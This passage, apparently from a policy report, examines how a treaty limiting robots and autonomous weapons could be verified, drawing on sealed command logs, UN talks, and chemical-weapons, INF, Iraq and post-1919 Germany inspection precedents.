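6. If there is good evidence that an attack was illegal, the inspectors ask for the record of that attack. They check that it matches the hash and that the command came before the shot.

A spy who stole the inspectors' database would find only times and meaningless strings, but these would still reveal roughly how many attacks a state had made and when, which some armies would want to hide.

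Gubrud and Altmann present this as a first sketch and admit that it's difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. It's even harder to prove that the person made a decision, because someone who approves every target a computer suggests may leave almost the same record as someone who considers each one. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to judge targets without relying on a machine's assessment, but a video of hands on a console can't show whether a commander did so. Harack and colleagues also ask whether records stored at military sites would match what a weapon did.

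The weapons have also changed since 2013. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, still argues for secure records and counts around 40 countries with armed uncrewed aircraft. But Ukraine alone now makes millions of drones a year, and many of them destroy themselves in a single attack, along with any recorder on board. The boxes on the consoles would survive, so inspectors could still see that someone gave a command, but they would have no record from the drone to show that it waited for that command. Armies also want autonomy partly because a drone that needs a human command is least useful when jamming cuts its link to the operator.

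In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose supplementing the sealed records with routine inspections of the places where companies and armies develop, test, make and store remotely operated weapons. They expect national intelligence to reveal any program big enough to be a serious strategic threat. In the 2013 paper they argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing in fully autonomous operation, which is hard to hide on a large scale. That argument is probably weaker now, because an army can do some of the testing in simulation and the rest on ranges where it already flies thousands of permitted drones.

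### The UN talks have not reached verification

Governments are still debating whether to have binding rules on autonomous weapons. A UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, the GGE on LAWS, has drafted possible elements of an agreement. Its *Rolling text* (December 18, 2025) would prohibit the use of weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. States would review their own weapons, test them and investigate incidents through "internal mechanisms". The draft would encourage them to share their review practices voluntarily. It doesn't provide for weapons declarations or international inspections.

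It does address software changes, and recommends that states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. It also recommends that states ensure a weapon can't significantly alter its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. Each state would check its own compliance, so a rival would learn nothing from these checks.

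The group produced another version in June 2026, which is listed among the documents of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It adopted a final report by consensus in early September, according to a UN transcript, but its members agreed on less than the consensus suggests. In another UN transcript, Turkey's delegate says the report's references to human control shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct control of a weapon, and that the group's work shouldn't become the basis for a binding instrument.

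Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed opening negotiations at the November conference in Geneva. Russia blocked formal negotiations, which any one party can do because the convention works by consensus (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*). The Associated Press reports that the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Anyone drafting a robot treaty before then will have no agreed inspection methods to borrow from these talks.

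### Factory robots are easier to check than weapons

Harack and colleagues acknowledge they have probably missed methods that would be reasonable for civilian devices, where transparency and security conflict less. They don't assess factory robots separately, so the right-hand column below is an inference from how factories work.

| Method | Armed drone | Factory arm |
|---|---|---|
| Block the AI from certain functions | Reveals the weapon's design | Rarely useful, because permitted and forbidden work need the same movements |
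| Make the hardware too weak | Reveals the quality of the electronics | Fails if a data center directs the arm |
| Check the installed model | Needs new hardware and restricts urgent updates | Inspectors can return to the same controller, but plants change their programs often |
| Check logs of use | Reveals military operations | Reveals trade secrets, but power, cables and storage are plentiful |

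Moving to a factory helps logging more than it helps the other verification methods. An arm bolted to the floor has a permanent power supply and a network cable, and nobody will jam it. Storage is cheap, though it might be a serious problem on a drone that operates for months. A recorder that logged the position of an arm's six joints 100 times a second, using four bytes for each, would produce about 76 gigabytes a year. A car plant with 2,000 arms would produce about 150 terabytes, enough to fill eight large hard drives. If the recorder also made one 32-byte hash per arm per day, the inspectors would have to store only the hashes, which would take up about 23 megabytes a year for the whole plant.

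Many plants already keep part of this record. Robot controllers log faults and operating hours, and car makers track each vehicle through the main stages of assembly to trace defects later. Inspectors could compare these logs with the plant's declared output, as they would compare chip-hours with declared computing jobs.

A company licensed to make washing machines might declare that its line produces 300,000 a year. At 90 seconds each, the line's robot arms should have worked for 7,500 hours, but suppose their logs record 8,400. In the extra 900 hours, the line could have made 1,800 humanoids, at one every half hour. The company might say that it spent the time on test runs and repairs, which is plausible because 900 hours is only about 11 percent of the total. Inspectors could then check the company's purchases for strain-wave gears, which washing machines don't need. At 14 gears each,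 1,800 humanoids would need 25,200.

The logs might also show what the arms were doing. The movements that fit a drum into a washing machine differ from those that attach a leg to a humanoid, so an inspector could spot a forbidden job even if it took no extra time. This method would work best with arms that repeat a fixed program. An AI-controlled arm varies its movements from one part to the next, and software could add harmless variations to make two jobs look more alike.

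All of this depends on honest logs, and the company writes them. A treaty would need a separate recorder in a sealed case, like the glass box, and preferably a sensor that the robot's software can't influence. One option is a clamp on the arm's power cable, similar to Kimpson's electric-current sensor for AI chips. It could at least show when the motors were working, and perhaps how hard, although the readings for heavy and light jobs can overlap. Inspectors would also have to fit recorders to millions of old robots, with controllers from many different makers.

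Software updates are still a problem in a factory, though a smaller one. A car plant changes its robot programs for every new model and adjusts them in between, so a treaty couldn't freeze the software. It could require the recorder to hash each new program when someone loads it. Inspectors would then know how often the software changed and could ask to examine a few randomly chosen versions. But they couldn't tell from a hash whether a new program was better at welding or could build robots without supervision. If the AI ran in a data center, they would also need the data center's records.

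Manufacturers also have secrets, such as their cycle times, defect rates and production methods. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol partly because effective checks could expose the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. A robot maker might worry just as much about inspectors from its main competitor's country. Sealed records would help because inspectors would open only small samples. Chemical companies have also operated under international inspections for decades.

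Of the sites that use ordinary industrial robots, arms factories would be the hardest to include in the treaty. A missile plant's logs would reveal how many missiles it makes, so its government would probably refuse to share them. But if the treaty exempted such plants, a state could put its forbidden robot-building line inside one.

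## What does chemical weapons inspection show about checking ordinary industry?

Chemical companies have been subject to international inspections since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997. Their plants pose much the same problem as a car plant full of robots, because a reactor that makes flame retardant one month might make an ingredient of nerve gas the next. The convention has 193 member states, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections. By the end of August 2025, it had made 4,891 industrial inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025).

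### A ban on purposes

Under the convention, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose such as industry, farming, medicine or policing. A waterworks can therefore legally keep chlorine, but filling a bomb with it is illegal. Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint ink, but a single chemical step turns it into mustard gas.

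Inspectors can't observe intentions, so the convention also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit the stated purpose. A company that buys 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol but sells only enough ink to use up five would have to explain the difference, just as a washing machine plant would have to explain why it bought strain-wave gears. Because the ban is based on purpose, a new nerve agent is illegal as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon, even if it is on no official list. A robot treaty could similarly forbid any plant, whatever its design, from building robots beyond its country's quota.

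### Three schedules and a fourth class

Because a ban on purposes doesn't tell inspectors which plants to visit, the Chemical Weapons Convention also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but companies don't make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals have important uses, and companies make them in bulk.

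A fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make none of the scheduled chemicals. The OPCW (2012) explains that inspectors visit these plants because their equipment and processes are complex enough that an owner could convert them to making chemical weapons. These plants are the closest match to a car plant that could switch to building robots.

The thresholds below come from the convention's Verification Annex and refer to yearly quantities.

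| Class | Examples | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 grams for most sites | Every declared site | Varies by site | Varies by site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
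| Other chemical production facilities | Most other carbon-based chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

No country may hold more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Governments enforce this limit with licenses, and Britain had 11 licensed organizations in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Inspection thresholds are exactly ten times the declaration thresholds only for Schedule 2, although a guide by India's national authority, NACWC, gives that ratio as a general rule.

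Inspectors also have fewer rights at lower-risk plants. They can examine production records at a Schedule 2 plant, but at Schedule 3 and fourth-class plants they can see records only if the host government agrees that this would help.

### One visit, from notice to report

Suppose a plant in France makes 5,000 tonnes a year of a flame retardant that contains phosphorus. Nerve agents contain phosphorus too, so the plant is a natural candidate for a fourth-class inspection. The visit would go roughly like this:

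1. The OPCW notifies the French government at least 120 hours before the inspectors reach the plant, and the government alerts the company.
2. A small team lands at an agreed airport, where officials may check its equipment. Government escorts take the team to the plant.
3. Managers brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the site's layout, products and safety rules.
4. The inspectors walk through the declared plant and compare its reactors, pipes and stores with what the declared product needs. Unusually heavy ventilation, for example, would prompt questions.
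5. They may take samples and test them on the spot for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Samples can go to an outside laboratory only if France agrees.
6. Within 24 hours of finishing, the team goes through its preliminary findings with the French side.
7. The team writes its final report within 10 days. France can add comments, and the report reaches the head of the OPCW within 30 days.

Companies know in advance what to expect from an inspection. A UK government guide (2016) gives separate advice for each class of site and includes a template of the preliminary findings report.

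During the walk through the plant, the company can use managed access, the rules that let it hide unrelated secrets while inspectors check compliance. Staff may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. To protect recipes, they can limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals. On a large site, they may ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

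Most of these measures would work in a robot plant, but logging off the computers would hide the most important evidence. In a chemical plant, inspectors can learn what they need from the reactor even if its control screen is off. To find out whether robot arms work without human supervision, inspectors need access to the software or a trustworthy log of its use. They would have to agree with the host beforehand on which records stay open.

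The inspections mostly find errors in paperwork. The OPCW (2025) reports that inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" about compliance in its 200 industrial inspections in 2024. Eleven inspections left issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the declaration include more information. Three teams arrived at plants that were on the inspection list only because of declaration errors. Correcting declarations gives inspectors a more accurate list of sites to choose from.

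### How the OPCW chooses plants

The OPCW picks which fourth-class plants to inspect by a weighted lottery, described in its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). An algorithm scores each plant for its relevance to the convention. The OPCW then sorts the plants it hasn't yet inspected into three equal pools by score, and takes about 70 percent of its inspections from the top pool. The median score is 55 in the top pool, 9 in the middle pool and 1 in the bottom pool.

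Within a pool, a plant's score hardly affects its chance of being picked. Overall, the plants that matter most are still more likely to be picked. Those with the highest scores made up 22 percent of inspectable plants but accounted for 40 percent of the visits planned for 2022. Low-scoring plants also have some chance of a visit, so a government can't count on inspectors ignoring any type of plant. Plants can be picked again after a visit, though a change in 2019 made quick repeats less likely.

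The convention also limits how often inspectors can visit. No Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or fourth-class site has to accept more than two routine visits a year. For Schedule 3 and fourth-class sites together, a country's yearly limit is three visits plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can receive up to eight visits a year. A country with 340 sites reaches the maximum, so one with 1,000 sites still receives at most 20, an average of one visit per site every 50 years.

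Britain had about 70 such sites in 2024 and received six visits, apparently its limit, or about one visit per site every 12 years. The cap keeps inspections from burdening large industries, but it also makes visits to any given site rarest in the countries where a secret program would have the most plants to hide among. When a country reaches its limit, the OPCW moves the remaining visits elsewhere. In the plan for 2022, Asia had 59 percent of the fourth-class sites but 51 percent of the visits. Most countries have few or no uninspected sites left, and the OPCW expects that four or five countries will soon hold nearly all of those that remain.

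### A visit every 32 years

The site and visit numbers below come from the OPCW's report on 2024. The last two columns assume that visits continue at the same rate and that every site in a class has the same chance of a visit each year.

| Class | Declared sites | Inspectable sites | Visits in 2024 | Average interval | Chance of no visit in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years | Under 1% |
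| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years | 13% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years | 76% |
| Other facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years | 73% |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years | 70% |

A fourth-class site had about a 3.1 percent chance of a visit each year (137 in 4,441). If all such sites were equally likely to be chosen each year, a site would have a 73 percent chance of going ten years without a visit (0.969^10). That figure would fall only to 69 percent if the OPCW never returned to a site until it had visited all the others. Under the split planned for 2022, the highest-scoring sites would be visited about once every 18 years on average, and each would have a 56 percent chance of going ten years without a visit.

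A government could also stop cheating before inspectors came. A fourth-class plant that broke the rules for two years would have about a 6 percent chance of being visited in that time. If ten plants did so, inspectors would have a 47 percent chance of visiting at least one. These odds might deter a government with a lot to lose from exposure and little to gain from the weapon, but a government that expected to gain a lot would probably accept a 6 percent risk.

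Visits used to be somewhat more frequent. The OPCW made 241 industrial inspections each year from 2015 to 2019. The pandemic reduced the number to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and it had recovered only to 200 by 2024. The OPCW (2025) has budgeted for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, which would bring the average interval between visits down to 21 years. India pressed for a return to 241 in *Agenda Item 13* (2025), as did Britain in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

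The OPCW may not be able to pay for its inspections. It has about 500 staff and a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of the year's money, largely because the United States hadn't paid. Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. A robot inspectorate would also depend on contributions from the countries it inspected, and the two largest contributors would probably be the United States and China.

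### Declared stocks and hidden ones

The convention's greatest success is the destruction of the weapons that governments declared. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Governments also declared 97 production plants. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful work. Inspectors could watch weapons go into an incinerator and compare the total with the declaration, but they had no comparable way to find weapons that a government had not declared.

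Syria left a lot out of its declaration when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. It declared and gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified their destruction. But the declaration didn't match what inspectors were finding. From 2014 they raised 26 issues with the Syrian government, which amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and work on six more warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the issues were still open. Meanwhile, investigators identified the Syrian armed forces as the perpetrator of several chemical attacks.

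After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that the old government had deliberately left many important parts of its program undeclared. By March 2026 the OPCW (2026) thought that more than 100 locations might have been involved, and it had visited 20 of them. Inspectors had therefore known for a decade that the declaration was false but had been unable to find most of what was missing. Detecting the false declaration was an achievement for verification, because it gave other governments good grounds not to trust Syria, but it didn't stop the attacks.

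Russia's case involved much smaller quantities. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock of almost 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement. OPCW laboratories confirmed the identity of the poison but didn't say who had made it. Member states didn't add Novichoks to the schedules until 2019. The ban on making any toxic chemical for use as a weapon already covered them, but routine inspections of declared plants would probably not have found a laboratory that made a few grams.

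A robot treaty would be easier to verify than a chemical weapons ban in one respect, because it could tolerate small violations as long as inspectors caught the large ones. Enough nerve agent to kill many people fits in a perfume bottle, but a few dozen hidden robots would hardly affect the balance of power.

The convention allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, which the accused state has no right to refuse. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote against it. The state can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives, while inspectors watch the exits. Once inside, inspectors have up to 84 hours. Under managed access, the state can close off an area, but it must then make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion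 in some other way.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, including in Syria or Russia, although the OPCW practices them regularly. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples instead. Governments probably hesitate because a request might expose their intelligence sources or invite a retaliatory request. A search that found nothing would also help the accused, even if the inspectors had gone to the wrong building. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but after almost 30 years without a request, a government might reasonably doubt that anyone will make one.

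The timetable would suit rules about factory equipment better than rules about software. In 108 hours, a company would struggle to move a humanoid assembly line out past inspectors at the gates, but it could easily reload the software on every controller in the building.

The convention lets police use tear gas but bans armies from using it as a method of warfare. At the end of 2024, 137 countries had declared that they held tear gas or similar agents, but they don't have to accept regular inspections of these stocks. Laboratories have found the tear gas CS in three sets of samples that Ukraine collected along the front line. The OPCW says it can't verify that countries use such agents only as the convention allows. A treaty that let robots work in factories but not on robot-building lines would have the same problem, unless it gave inspectors rights that the chemical convention doesn't.

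### A version for robots

A robot treaty modeled on the convention would allow robots and automated factories in general, forbid certain uses, and sort plants by risk. The classes and thresholds below are one example.

- **Class A** covers robot-building lines without human workers. States declare all of them, and no state may build more than 500 robots a year this way, for research. This is the equivalent of the 1-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals.
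- **Class B** covers other robot makers and the makers of specialized joints. They declare themselves above 100 robots or 1,000 joints a year, and inspectors may visit above ten times those amounts.
- **Class C** covers large makers of dual-use parts such as motors, magnets and controllers.
- **Class D** covers any other plant that uses more than 100 robots and could therefore be converted.

Nobody seems to publish a count of plants by the number of robots they use, so the number of sites is a guess. If plants with more than 100 robots hold half of the world's 5 million industrial robots and average 300 each, Class D has about 8,300 plants. The figures for the other classes are even rougher.

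The number of inspectors needed depends mainly on how often they visit. The table is based on quarterly visits to robot makers and yearly visits to convertible plants, because General Motors delivered its first products within one to eight months when it converted plants in wartime and during the pandemic. The inspector-days per visit match the OPCW's 2024 figures for the corresponding class of chemical site.

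| Class | Sites | Visits to each site | Inspector-days per visit | Inspector-days per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 a year | 21 | 1,680 |
| B | 1,000 | 4 a year | 18 | 72,000 |
| C | 3,000 | 1 every 5 years | 10 | 6,000 |
| D | 8,300 | 1 a year | 8 | 66,400 |
| Total | 12,320 | | | About 146,000 |

If each inspector spends 100 days a year at sites, the treaty needs about 1,460 inspectors. That is around 66 times the work the OPCW put into industrial inspections in 2024. At the OPCW's verification cost of about €9,400 per inspector-day, the inspections would cost €1.4 billion a year, or 17 times the OPCW's whole budget. Governments could afford this if they thought the danger was serious, since it is roughly a ninth of what the US Navy paid for the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford. Recruiting 1,460 people who understand robot controllers and don't already work for robot companies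 might take longer than raising the money.

At the OPCW's actual visit rates, the same list of sites would need only about 530 visits a year and 63 inspectors. An average Class D plant would then go 32 years between visits, long enough for its owner to convert it to building robots and back many times.

A robot treaty would also have to drop the convention's limits on visits. The limit of two visits a year to each site rules out quarterly inspections. The limit for each country would be a bigger problem. China has about 46 percent of the world's industrial robots, so it might have 3,800 Class D plants. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would need 190 years to see them all. The United States would have little reason to trust a treaty with such a limit, though China might refuse to sign one without it.

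Thresholds also create a loophole. Under the Class B rule, a workshop that builds 900 robots a year must declare itself but needn't admit inspectors. A state with 500 of these workshops could build 450,000 robots a year without a routine visit. Lower thresholds would close the loophole but add thousands of small sites to inspect. The rule could instead count the combined output of all sites under the same owner or government, but a state that wanted to cheat could disguise who owns them.

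Trade records would be of limited help in verifying limits on robots. In 2024 the OPCW compared exporting and importing countries' declarations of chemical shipments for the previous year. Of 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, 567 (70 percent) showed discrepancies, even though governments had been filing these declarations for more than 25 years. Nearly all the discrepancies were probably innocent, caused by different reporting rules or shipments that crossed a border around New Year. Robot shipments should be easier to reconcile than tonnes of liquid because robots come in whole units with serial numbers, but a new treaty would still start with many mismatches that someone would have to investigate.

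### Physical proof and the will to cheat

Chemical weapons leave traces that are hard to remove. In November 2018 inspectors found a Schedule 2 chemical at a research center in Barzah, Syria. Six years later the government still hadn't given them enough information to close the case. The OPCW can also split a sample between two independent laboratories, so an accused state can't blame one technician's mistake.

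If a company deletes a program that let its robots build other robots unsupervised, however, no residue remains on the arms for a laboratory to test. But hidden robots are physical evidence, and an inspector who finds 5,000 undeclared humanoids in a warehouse doesn't need to know what software they ran. The chemical precedent therefore supports limits on the number or production of robots more than limits on their abilities or use.

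Chemical inspectors rarely take samples in ordinary industry, which narrows the contrast with robot inspections. They took samples in six of the 200 inspections in 2024, and in no more than 11 in any year since 2015. In the rest, they relied on equipment, interviews and whatever records they could see, all of which a robot inspector would also have. Samples matter most when inspectors have a suspicion to resolve.

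Limits on chemical weapons and limits on robots differ more in governments' motives than in inspection methods. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) describes a general view that chemical weapons have little military use, and only eight countries declared stocks of them. A government that complies with the convention gives up a weapon it probably didn't want, and its chemical companies lose almost no sales. Thousands of industrial inspections have not uncovered a proven weapons program. Inspections may deter cheating, but the results would be much the same if hardly anyone had tried to cheat.

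Nearly every industrial country wants more robots, and a government that secretly exceeded a cap would gain workers as well as military strength. Its companies would also want the cap to fail. Chemical companies could support their treaty because it left their ordinary business alone, and the OPCW praised Britain's inspected sites for "first-class co-operation". Robot makers would have a reason to cooperate less, because their sales would depend on an inspector's count.

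The convention gives countries an economic reason to join. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with the four states that have not joined. Members of a robot treaty could likewise refuse to sell precision gears, controllers and finished robots to countries that stayed out. This would put real pressure on a country that imports its robots, but much less on China, which could supply itself.

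## What happened when inspectors monitored weapons plants and machine tools?

Inspectors visit most ordinary chemical plants for about a day every few decades. A robot treaty would need much closer monitoring, which governments have tried at missile plants, in Iraq, and in Germany after the First World War. Governments also abandoned a plan to inspect biotechnology sites. A few manufacturers now sell machine tools that stop working if someone moves them.

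### One gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the permitted SS-25. Both left the plant in similar canisters on similar rail cars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters, so inspectors had to detect a 20-centimeter difference inside a closed canister.

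The treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but never go inside. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) sets out the procedure:

1. Every vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20 or its longest stage leaves through one portal, with one road and one rail line. The site has at most two other exits, both with sensors.
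2. Inspectors may weigh and measure any vehicle. If it is too small or too light, they let it go.
3. The host declares each larger shipment in advance and states whether it contains a missile.
4. If the host says there is no missile, inspectors may look inside the vehicle. If there is one, they measure the canister and take an image of its contents.
5. Eight times a year, they may have a canister opened.

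The X-ray scanner for the fourth step, called CargoScan, arrived late. American experts declared it ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials then objected over safety, operating procedures and tape storage. In March three rail cars carrying missiles left without a scan, and the US secretary of state protested. According to the US On-Site Inspection Agency's official history, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and settled the dispute. Scanning began by the end of the month, almost 21 months after the first inspectors arrived, which is long enough for a robot fleet that doubled every year to more than triple.

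In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the think tank IFP says people cite the scanner as key to making the treaty possible. That seems too strong, since inspectors worked without it for those 21 months, although the US government didn't consider the monitoring complete until the scanner was running. Fist also says the scanner measured the missile without exposing the rest of its design. A similar machine could count the humanoids in a sealed truck without revealing much about their electronics.

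Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in May 2001, and American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under another treaty, START, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). No evidence has emerged that an SS-20 left the plant while they were watching.

Robots are much smaller than the items weapons inspectors looked for. Soviet inspectors at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, checked cargo only if it was more than 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. A crated humanoid is about two meters long, so it would have left unchecked under those rules. Inspectors at a robot plant would have to search delivery vans and probably employees' cars, because a few robot joints fit in a trunk. They would also miss robots that the plant keeps for its own production line unless they counted incoming parts.

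Portal monitoring also reveals nothing about other plants. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Coats says Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, probably by the mid-2000s. The Novator design bureau developed it, not the Votkinsk plant, so American inspectors still at Votkinsk had no reason to see it.

### Tags and cameras in Iraq

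After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometers. A UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) then had to make sure Iraqi industry didn't start making them again. Iraq could still legally make shorter-range missiles, pesticides and machine parts, so inspectors had to watch dual-use equipment in working factories. This makes Iraq the closest precedent for monitoring robots in a car plant.

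UNSCOM's self-assessment, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), gives the size of the system.

| | Missile monitoring | Chemical monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Sites on the inspection list | About 80 | 166 |
| Cameras | 74 at 15 sites | 30 at 7 sites |
| Tagged dual-use equipment | 38 items | 833 items at 20 sites |
| Inspectors living in Iraq | 5 to 7 | 12 to 14 |

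The missile inspectors chose about 50 "check points", stages of production that a critical part had to pass through, and put cameras on most of them instead of trying to watch everything. One check point was the flow-forming machine that shapes the combustion chamber of a rocket engine. By counting the chambers, inspectors could estimate how many missiles Iraq could build. Tamper-proof tags showed whether a listed machine was still in place, and Iraq had to give 30 days' notice before moving tagged chemical equipment.

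Inspectors could use check points in a declared robot plant too. A humanoid's joints need calibration after assembly, so inspectors could count the robots with cameras on the calibration stands. A car plant that makes no robots would have none to count, so inspectors there would have to look for new equipment instead.

The missile team made about 350 visits a year, mostly without notice, or roughly four per listed site. Visits that frequent could catch a factory conversion that takes several months. With the same number of inspectors per site, the 8,300 convertible plants in the earlier treaty example would require about 620 inspectors. UNSCOM expected to need more than twice as many people per site, or over 1,200 in total. Its missile inspectors also didn't regularly search computers or documents, and people inspecting robots would have to search both to check how the machines were used.

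UNSCOM was confident that it could monitor declared missile work and would detect the production of a large missile force inside Iraq. It could not rely on finding design work or a few prototypes, even at sites it already visited, because staff could remove the evidence before inspectors arrived. If Iraq modified a few of its existing missiles, inspectors might take up to three years to discover it. Most of these gaps would matter less in a robot treaty because it could tolerate small violations.

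The 150-kilometer limit also caused a problem. Iraq developed a missile with a declared range of 149 kilometers, which requires the same technology as a slightly longer range. When inspectors returned in late 2002, they found that a later version had exceeded the limit in tests, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under their supervision. A robot treaty that limited payload or autonomy would encourage similar designs just under the limit.

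### Four years of deception, then a false alarm

In April 1995 UNSCOM reported that it broadly understood Iraq's past missile work and that Iraq was cooperating fully with the monitoring (United Nations, *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation*, 1995). Four months later Hussein Kamal, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a large store of documents. They showed that Iraq had misled the inspectors for four years and had continued some banned work under their monitoring. In one secret project, engineers had tried to convert antiaircraft missiles to strike ground targets.

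Purchase records worked better than visits for detecting Iraq's biological weapons work. The same April report said that Iraq couldn't account for all the biological materials it had bought and had probably used some of them to make weapons. In July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. This supports checking a robot maker's purchases as well as visiting its plant.

The opposite mistake, believing that a state still has weapons it has destroyed, had worse consequences. Iraq secretly destroyed many banned weapons in 1991 and later produced few records to prove it. In 1999 UNSCOM therefore said it couldn't verify Iraq's claim that it had no banned weapons left. The United States invaded in 2003, largely on the claim that Iraq still had them, and American investigators then found no stockpiles. A state that scrapped 100,000 robots without witnesses could find it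 just as hard to prove that they were gone.

Iraq did not freely agree to this monitoring. The Security Council approved the plan in October 1991, but Iraq accepted it only in November 1993 (United Nations, 1994), while under a trade embargo. Monitoring ended in December 1998, when the inspectors withdrew and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, doubted that future inspectors would have the same power to go anywhere at any time. No government would grant a rival that power without getting something comparable in return.

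The inventories also lost their value once the inspectors were gone. Before the invasion, UNMOVIC (2005) knew of about 7,900 dual-use items at 109 Iraqi sites. Satellite images later showed that some of the sites were damaged or stripped, but UNMOVIC couldn't tell where all the missing equipment had gone.

### Germany after 1919

The Allies had tried something similar on a larger scale after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines, and allowed only approved factories to make arms. From 1920 to January 1927, an Inter-Allied Military Control Commission checked compliance. It had about 1,000 members at its peak. Its officers could go anywhere in Germany, and they made tens of thousands of visits to factories, barracks and depots.

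The commission was very good at eliminating weapons it could see. Germany destroyed over 30,000 artillery guns and more than 4 million rifles. Factories were harder to disarm because the same lathe could turn a shell case or a railway axle. The Allies argued with Germany, and among themselves, about which machines a former arms plant could keep for civilian work. They generally wanted to destroy specialized arms machinery, but removing every general-purpose lathe would have ruined the civilian economy that was supposed to pay reparations.

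German officials and companies resisted throughout. Inspectors normally told German liaison officers where they were going, which gave factories time to hide things. Crowds attacked inspectors in Passau and Ingolstadt in 1922. Germans who reported hidden weapons risked prosecution for treason, and nationalist gangs murdered some of them. Inspections largely stopped in 1923 while French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr. During the Second World War, Gustav Krupp boasted that his company had fooled the commission and preserved its expertise in making arms.

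Germany carried out some of its most important evasion abroad, where the commission had no powers. The aircraft maker Junkers opened a plant near Moscow, German pilots trained at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and German engineers designed submarines through a company in The Hague. UNSCOM also listed work abroad among the things its monitoring couldn't be relied on to find. A robot treaty would have the same weakness if companies could build robots in countries that hadn't joined.

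The commission still slowed German rearmament by destroying weapons and machinery, even though it couldn't destroy the knowledge of how to make them. Germany couldn't have fought a major war in the 1920s, and it needed several years to rebuild its forces after Hitler took power in 1933. After the commission left, the League of Nations had the right to investigate Germany but never used it, just as no government has ever requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons.

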